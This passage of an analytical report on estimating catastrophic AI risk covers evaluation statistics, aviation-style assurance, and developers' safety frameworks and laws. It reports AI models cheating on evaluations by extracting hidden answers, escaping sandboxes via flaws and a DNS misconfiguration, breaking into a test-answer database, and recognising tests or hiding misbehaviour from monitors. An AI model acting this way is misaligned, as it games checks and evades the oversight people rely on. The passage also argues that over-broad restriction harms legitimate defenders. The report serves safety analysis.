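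Anyone estimating a catastrophic risk has to define the event and the period. Longterm Wiki summarises a study that defined both, in which the median expert thought that certain advances in AI would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. Experts also thought that safeguards on AI and checks on orders of synthetic DNA could bring the risk almost back to its original level. Readers know what would count as such an epidemic. But nobody could confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", a common definition of existential catastrophe, because humanity might always recover later. The wording of the question matters too. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute revised a result in its *Introducing LEAP*, because the survey had asked people to predict others' judgements but the institute had reported the answers as plain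 probabilities.

The developer chooses to estimate the risk that, within a year of the model's release, someone uses its help to start an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. She assumes, for illustration, that 10 to 100 people will make a serious attempt, and that each has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The risk is then between 0.01% and about 10%. She should give this whole range and her reasons for the figures behind it.

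She should also report how much the result depends on each assumption. The chance of success varies by a factor of 100 and the number of attempts by only a factor of 10, so learning more about the first would usually help more. If tests showed that nobody had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the top of the range would fall to about 1%.

Now suppose she adds safeguards, and her team calculates that they reduce the risk to one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the team is wrong and the safeguards do nothing, the overall risk is between about 0.0006% and 0.5%. The upper figure is about 5,000 times the team's estimate, so she would mislead people if she reported only that estimate.

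If she relies on forecasters, she should report how accurate they have been on similar questions. Nobody has a record of predicting AI-enabled epidemics, but people have made forecasts about some of the things she assumes. For example, forecasters greatly overestimated how well the LLM group would do in the trial by Hong and colleagues. That is a reason to distrust similar guesses about novices, although one trial cannot show that forecasters always guess too high.

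The developer should also say in advance what would change her estimate. If outside testers got around the safeguards within a week, she might raise her probability that the safeguards do nothing from 5% to 50%, which would raise the top of her range to about 5%. *Unprecedented Catastrophes* recommends that people who disagree about a danger agree before a test on which way each result should move their estimates. A critic who thinks the developer's range is far too low can still agree with her on this, and the result would then bring their estimates closer together.

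## What a passed test shows

A developer who would raise her estimate of a risk if outside testers got around her safeguards should also lower it if they try and fail. How far she should lower it depends on how often they try and how likely they would be to succeed if the safeguards were weak.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of getting around the safeguards, and the attempts are independent. The probability that N attempts in a row fail is (1 − p)^N, which is small when p is large. At 95% confidence, N failed attempts rule out every p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the p for which

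(1 − p)^N = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when N is large the limit is close to 3/N. It is about 1% after 300 failed attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the limit would have been about 1.6%. The developer's credence that p is below the limit also depends on what she knew before the test, so it need not be 95%.

Establishing very low failure rates by testing alone takes far too long. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of an airliner type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which allows roughly one critical failure per billion hours. After n hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. Even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure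 would therefore take a billion hours of testing to establish, or about 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies of the system at once would still take more than 100 years. Either way, 95% confidence would take three times as long, by the 3/N rule.

### What earlier evidence adds

Aviation authorities certify airliners anyway, and the safety record suggests they are right to. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that reviewers consider how the developers designed and checked the system as well as the test result, so they already have some confidence that it contains no critical faults.

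Rushby gives a formula for software. Let q be the reviewers' credence that a program has no critical faults, and let f be the probability that a faulty program fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is

q + (1 − q) × (1 − f)^n

If q is 0.9 and f is one in a million, the chance of a million flights without a failure is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94%. For 100 million flights it is about 90%, since a faulty program would almost certainly have failed by then. The chance never drops below 90%, because a program without faults does not fail.

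A 90% chance that a program has no faults may not be good enough. Rushby points out that authorities who certified ten types of aircraft on this basis should expect one of them to have faults. They therefore also need to know how a faulty program would behave, but nobody knows f for an undiscovered fault. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo worked out which assumption about f gives the most pessimistic prediction, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference.

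For example, suppose reviewers are 95% confident that a program has no critical faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in the test. One that hardly ever causes a failure will probably stay hidden for the next 10n hours too. The worst case is in between, at about one failure per 4n hours. A program with such a fault has a 78% chance of passing the test but only a 9% chance of surviving the next 10n hours. The chance that a program which passed will survive them is then

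(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78 × 0.09) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 0.96

So the chance of another 10n hours without a failure is at least 96%, whatever f is. If the reviewers had known nothing and treated every failure rate as equally likely, the chance would have been 1 in 11, or about 9%. The table gives the worst case for other starting points.

| Confidence before the test that there are no critical faults | Chance of another 10n hours without a failure, at worst |
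|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.3% |

Most of this assurance comes from the evidence reviewers had before the test. The test mainly rules out faults that would cause trouble soon, which is useful because an authority doesn't have to vouch for a billion hours on the first day. Bloomfield and Rushby say about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to let the first few aircraft fly for a few months. Those flights count as evidence for a longer period. If each period is ten times as long as the whole record before it, the record passes a billion hours after five periods.

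The method fails if the reviewers' initial confidence is unjustified. Rushby says the development of MCAS, the automatic control system involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, seems to have violated every principle of safety engineering. Reviewers who use the 95% row of the table may belong in the 50% row, and they would see the same test result in either case.

AI developers have trouble with both parts of the method. They do not understand their models well enough to be 95% confident in advance that a model has no dangerous abilities, and they replace a model long before it has built up a record like an airliner's.

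### When a dangerous model would also pass

A model passes an evaluation for dangerous abilities if the evaluators don't find any. The strength of a pass as evidence that the model is harmless depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a harmless model would pass with how often a dangerous one would. Suppose a harmless model would pass 95% of the time, and a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that her model is dangerous.

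| Chance that a dangerous model would pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Credence in danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 12% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 19% |

A longer test does not necessarily help. If a dangerous model passes because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, it may pass a thousand questions for the same reason it passed the first ten.

Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and evaluators often do it badly. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The best agent met 40.8% of the grading criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%), but one-sentence hints showed that agents had knowledge they had not used. The scores without hints therefore understated what a more skilful user could get out of the agents. The researchers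 work for a start-up that sells such research, and each agent tried each task only once, so the exact scores matter less than the effect of the hints.

Telling people to use a model more may not be enough. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some participants hardly used the LLMs while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (pieces of words) with them, but the heavier users were no more successful at growing cells. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models did. An attacker who writes better questions than the average participant could therefore have got more help from the same models.

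Test tasks may also differ from the real ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI told the model to post some results only to an internal channel, but the project's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. A half-hour test would have missed this behaviour, and OpenAI says its existing evaluations had not captured the failures it saw in internal use.

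OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from these failures. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. This is good evidence of how the safeguards handle failures OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence of how they handle new ones.

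Unrepresentative tasks can cause false alarms too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the research tasks AI can do at OpenAI and Google, because benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade. Recent results from METR give his argument some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

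Mistakes in a test can hide an ability. If evaluators raise the alarm at a score of 80 out of 100, but the answer key is wrong on 25 questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 75 and passes. METR removed some flawed tasks from its tests in January 2026, according to the online post *METR Time Horizons*. Two months later, METR described a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting the mistake lowered METR's results for recent AI models by up to 20%.

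Scoring rules can mislead even if every answer is right. Of the 60 participants with LLMs who requested DNA fragments, Hong and colleagues recorded 56 as having asked for the correct ones, but many of those 56 had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only the 29 whose fragments and method could have worked, which raises the success rate in the lab from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

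Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to confirm the assumptions behind the tests. Such checks make a pass more informative, as long as the written reasoning reflects how the model chose its answers.

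In the worst case, a pass should increase suspicion. Suppose a harmless but clumsy model has an 80% chance of completing a behavioural test without doing anything alarming, while a model that hides its intentions has a 90% chance. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was hiding its intentions should raise that to about 22% after a pass.

### A trial with a null result

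Hong and colleagues took many precautions against bias in their trial, including registering the main outcome before the participants started and hiding each sample's group from the assessors. But they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, and only 6.6% and 5.2% did. They had chosen a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about the size they expected, which was nearly a tripling of the odds.

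If the models made no difference, a trial like this would find no significant difference about 95% of the time. If the trial had gone as planned, it would have had only a 10% chance of missing the expected effect, so a null result would have favoured no effect over the expected effect by a likelihood ratio of about 9.5. At the completion rates that Hong and colleagues observed, the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so the likelihood ratio against a tripling was only about 3.5 (0.95/0.27). Against a doubling it was about 1.5 (0.95/0.64), less than the 2.4 calculated from the exact numbers of finishers.

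Hong and colleagues got a narrower range by pooling all five tasks. They estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true factor lies in that range, and about an 85% probability that there was at least some improvement.

Some of the detailed results also suggest that the models helped. In the LLM group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Those 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a lead at one step tends to carry over to the next.

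The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 LLMs did not triple novices' success in these tasks, but it provides almost no evidence against a 40% improvement.

### One model, three measurements

METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people on a set of tasks and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model can work for two hours.

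In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The evaluation's result depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

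| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

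The scoring rules suit different questions. Someone who wants to know how the model will handle a legitimate task should count cheating as failure. But if the danger is that a model might break out of a restricted environment, finding a hidden answer is itself a sign of that ability. Counting it as a normal success is also wrong, because it does not show that the model could have done days of work without cheating. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years.

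The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. It covers random variation under the scoring rule METR chose, but not doubt about the rule itself, so a reader who saw only the first row would think METR knew much more than it did.

Even without cheating, METR would have had trouble measuring such a capable model. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. If a model completed every task, METR could say only that its horizon was longer than the test could measure. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise the result considerably. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude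 Opus 4.6.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had provided. Aviation reviewers also rely on what they knew before a test, but a trend is a weaker basis than an understanding of the design, because the model an evaluation most needs to catch is one that departs from the trend.

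METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring. The model misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed, which suggests that the company would also notice worse behaviour. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour.

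### What to ask of an evaluation

Under the proportional standard, people can base their confidence on an evaluation only if they know what claim the evaluators tested. A claim such as "Access to this model at least doubles a novice's chance of completing these tasks" is specific enough for a result to count for or against it, while "The model is safe" is too vague. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR named the two dangers it was assessing: the automation of AI research, and models that copy themselves and escape control.

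Evaluators should also choose their scoring rule before they see the results. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success. They did so before they knew which participants had used LLMs, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour either group.

The evaluators should then say how likely they were to detect the danger if it was there. A trial's statistical power gives part of the answer, but it does not cover poor elicitation or a model that recognises the test. The evaluators could measure the rest by testing models they know to be dangerous. Suppose they test 60 models with a dangerous ability, including some trained to hide it, and detect the ability in all 60. By the 3/N rule, the test misses less than about 5% of models like these. If harmless models pass 95% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least about 19 in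 favour of the model being harmless. A model that learned to hide an ability on its own might be harder to catch, so the ratio for a real model could be lower.

A result's error bars need to include how much the result varies under different reasonable choices about scoring and analysis. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they would run from about 5 hours to well over 270 hours. That range is too wide to be much use for comparing models, but a narrower one would have been misleading.

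Other people should be able to check the result. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the account of why novices failed because they had the transcripts and notebooks, though only a new trial with new participants could show how much of the original result was due to chance. Outsiders are less able to check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

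METR could publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. A second team with the same access could answer part of this criticism by analysing the data separately. METR (2025) describes two reporting standards that its staff contributed to. STREAM lists what companies should disclose about their evaluations, and AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

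The report should state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what tools and safeguards it had, who used it, and for how long. Hong and colleagues let novices use LLMs for 39 four-hour sessions and did not allow them to study the tasks at home. Their result does not cover a trained biologist, a group working together, or someone with a year to spend on the tasks. It also does not cover software that combines several models, which nobody in the trial had.

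AI evaluations also need an expiry date. METR introduced a harder set of tasks in January 2026 and reported in its February progress report that the best models could already do nearly all of them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Like a safety case, a result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. A developer could state that a pass is valid for six months and lapses earlier if she changes the model or anyone gets it to do something the evaluators could not.

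## The standards that developers and regulators apply

Evaluators often cannot tell whether a model has a dangerous ability, but its developer still has to decide how well to protect it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help people make weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision about cyberattacks on 7 August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra.

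OpenAI counts a model's cyber abilities as critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Expert opinion and a few days of internal tests persuaded OpenAI that Astra might have critical abilities. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It did not say how likely it thought Astra was to have these abilities.

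### What it takes to rule out a danger

Neither company can have meant that ruling out a danger requires evidence that entails its absence. Anthropic said that ruling out the danger was "no longer" possible, which implies that it had been possible for earlier models, and OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as having High rather than Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, "even in the absence of direct evidence", and presents this as an example of a safety margin.

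On this reading, "cannot rule out" means that the probability of danger is high enough to make precautions worthwhile. Suppose that strict safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage on average if the model had critical abilities, but nothing otherwise. By the C/L rule, they are worth their cost if the probability of critical abilities is above 5%. A developer with a credence of 20% should adopt them, even though she thinks the model probably lacks those abilities. If further tests lower her credence to 1%, she can drop the safeguards without being certain that the model is safe.

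OpenAI's announcement, however, doesn't give such a level, and we can't infer one from the phrase "cannot rule out" alone. If one developer sets the level at 1% and another at 15%, only the first would apply strict safeguards to a model with a 10% chance of having critical abilities. Yet both could truthfully say that they apply strict safeguards whenever they cannot rule out the danger.

OpenAI also says in its framework that a low score on some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that a high score does not establish that the model has it, because the evaluations only approximate the real task. After a high score, whether the model has the ability therefore remains an open question until someone investigates further.

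With Astra, this took about three and a half weeks. The model got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of an operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

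By Clifford's reasoning, the August precautions would have been just as reasonable if the later tests had gone the other way.

### A containment assumption that failed

Just before the Astra decision, OpenAI's assumption that its agents would stay in an isolated test environment had failed. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the agents escaped and broke into a database containing the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

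Agents that could not get out could not have harmed anyone outside, but OpenAI was wrong to assume that these agents could not get out. That assumption was also least secure when OpenAI most needed it, because a model that is good at breaking into computer systems is likely to be good at breaking out of them. A better result on the test should therefore have made the company less confident that the test was contained.

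OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It considered these the riskiest activities, and did not monitor all the other runs in which models used tools. Like a list of hazards, this approach depended on the company's ability to anticipate every source of risk.

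After the incident, OpenAI stopped relying so heavily on containment. It redesigned its network so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet, extended its monitoring, and began to require stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping and a 1 in 10 chance of evading its monitors. If the two are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 1,000. But a model skilful enough to escape may also be good at hiding, and if monitors miss half of all escapes, the chance is 1 in 200.

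The company says that, based on tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had adequate protection against this attack but had not applied it to the original tests.

Containment failed again on 20 September. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training got limited internet access by using a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

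Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI published in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to "conclusively determine" that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is reasonable even under the proportional standard, although it sounds like the entailment standard, because a short pause does so little harm compared with another break-in. If a pause does a thousandth of the harm it would prevent, staff should pause the run even when they are 99% sure that the alarm is false. The rule would be much less reasonable if it required them to cancel the model.

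### What OpenAI requires before it goes ahead

"Cannot rule out" is a standard for adding safeguards. OpenAI also needs a standard for judging whether the safeguards are good enough to release a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High abilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model with Critical abilities, it must also meet this standard during development.

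OpenAI judged that Astra met this standard. In its tests of attempts to get around the model's cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got through. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success each time, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success. Attempts are probably not independent, however, and OpenAI has other safeguards, such as automatic filters and limits on who can use the most advanced abilities. The case for release therefore depends on how well all the safeguards work together.

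OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra is less inclined to cheat in this way. But even if there had been 100 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% under the 3/N rule, and a model that recognised that it was being tested might behave differently elsewhere.

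On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for an earlier decision, whether to continue a training run. OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that such a case could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

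The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the evidence that OpenAI proposes. Developers would review the training data, partly by hand, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks. They would use versions of the model from the training run to attack the model's own sandbox, and would keep records that nobody can alter. A monitoring system would automatically pause a run before it led to harm. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so meeting them would not show that a model is safe to release.

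OpenAI also recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are in a test, with a threshold for blocking the run. Such a threshold can be exact, but it sets a limit on a test result, not a required level of confidence that the run is safe. Suppose a developer stops any run in which the model mentions being tested more than 5% of the time. A model that scores 4% may continue, but we still wouldn't know whether the chance of a serious incident is one in ten or one in a million.

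Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried, among other things, that they rely on lists. He also wanted developers to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevents it or the model gives up. If a model tries to escape its sandbox 20 times and fails each time, a record of only successful escapes would omit alarming evidence about its behaviour.

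OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company applies these ideas after training, in three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI is less certain that a model behaves as intended, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains more access, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the products.

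At each stage, OpenAI judges from the evidence whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access, without stating a probability. An advantage of this approach is that evidence good enough for one stage need not be good enough for another. For example, a thousand tests in which a model has no internet access provide little evidence of what it will do with an employee's email account.

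Outside assessors will check parts of this reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Even if all four are true, a model might still try something new after release. But the claims are specific enough to be disproved, and a single attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third.

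Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says their access is less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

### What "low" and "very low" mean

Anthropic's system cards and risk reports from 2026 describe some risks as "low" or "very low". These ratings are compatible with the proportional standard, since a very low risk is still a risk. In 2024, Anthropic researchers said that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The 2026 ratings are less informative than such a limit would be.

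The difference matters because developers release many models. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster in 50 releases if each release carries the same independent risk. Different readers could reasonably call any of these per-release risks very low.

| Risk per release | Chance of a disaster in 50 releases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% |

A developer who cannot defend a single number for a risk could still say that "very low" means below 0.1%. If her evidence does not support even that bound, calling the risk "very low" overstates what she knows.

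Readers also need to know why a risk was judged low. The model could lack a dangerous ability, it could have the ability but not be inclined to use it, or safeguards could be enough to stop it. The first reason may not hold for a more capable successor, and the second is weaker if the model recognises that it is being tested. The third can fail suddenly if someone finds a way around the safeguards. Two models with the same "very low" risk may therefore need very different kinds of monitoring.

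### What the law asks for

Laws on frontier AI do not require proof of safety either. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a threshold far below the scale that Buhl and colleagues call catastrophic.

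Developers who sign the EU Code agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They define the criteria themselves, but must justify them and include a safety margin for what their tests might have missed. For example, if a model would be dangerous if it could score 80 on some test, and the developer thinks a more skilful user could get 15 points more out of it, the developer should treat a score of 65 in its own testing as dangerous. OpenAI similarly says that it treats the performance it gets from a model in a single round of testing as a minimum.

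OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is less demanding than Rushby's test of indefeasibility, because OpenAI can go ahead as long as it writes such conditions down. The list is useful if the company then watches for those conditions. For example, if a developer lists "someone publishes a reliable way around our filters", everyone knows to reconsider whether the risks are acceptable when that happens.

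SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, comes closest to stating a standard of justification. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer who wrongly says that her model is safe can therefore comply if she had good enough reasons. Sincerity alone is not enough, so the exception would not have helped Clifford's shipowner. The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

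Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. An auditor can establish fairly easily whether a developer ran the tests it described and whether the right people approved the result. A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder to audit. If the developer has written that it will not release a model with more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the auditor can look for evidence that the risk is higher. But a developer that has written only that the risk must be acceptable may leave the auditor with nothing to check except whether it thought the risk was acceptable.

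### Whether the standards are too loose

Many critics think that developers have left themselves too much discretion. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2025) that she was worried about "moving the goalposts" and that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk less priority in their guidelines just as their models came close to posing it. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

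The clause about rivals changes what OpenAI promises in the framework. A rival's release might affect how much harm OpenAI could prevent by holding back its own model, and therefore the right decision, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's model is safe. If OpenAI relaxed a requirement for this reason, it would need to say that the model was as dangerous as before and that it was accepting more of the risk.

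Who applies the standard also matters. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments across the industry to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready. In each case, the developer decides whether its safeguards are ready, and it would lose money by halting.

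Since July, the standards have sometimes led OpenAI to make costly decisions. It delayed Astra, stopped training its most capable models in September and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within the user's instructions. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much the standards required. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and said that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, critics could have disputed that judgement but could not have shown that OpenAI had broken the rule.

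David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks the main problem is culture, not a missing rule. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants AI companies to have the layers of protection against human error that nuclear plants and busy airports have. California's attorney general makes a similar complaint in a lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety. No court has tested that claim yet. If Robinson is right, a more exact standard would help less than its supporters hope, because people in a hurry can be as careless in estimating a probability as in calling a risk "acceptable".

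OpenAI has proposed applying the same standards across the industry. On 30 November, it called for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common rules would let a cautious company wait without falling behind its rivals, so it would have one less reason to call weak evidence sufficient.

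OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence need a measure that outsiders can check. The company suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits.

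### Whether they treat ignorance as danger

The opposite criticism is that "cannot rule out" makes ignorance a reason for restrictions. OpenAI's phrase "even in the absence of direct evidence" is open to this objection. If a company may restrict a model only because nobody has shown that it is harmless, it could restrict any model, and the people who lose access would have no evidence to challenge.

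OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Suppose that unrestricted access would let defenders prevent $200 million of damage, but would lead to $1 billion of damage from attacks if the model had critical abilities. Restricting access would then reduce expected damage only if the probability of critical abilities were above 20%. A developer who restricted access at a probability of 2% because she "could not rule out" the danger would, on average, cause more harm than she prevented.

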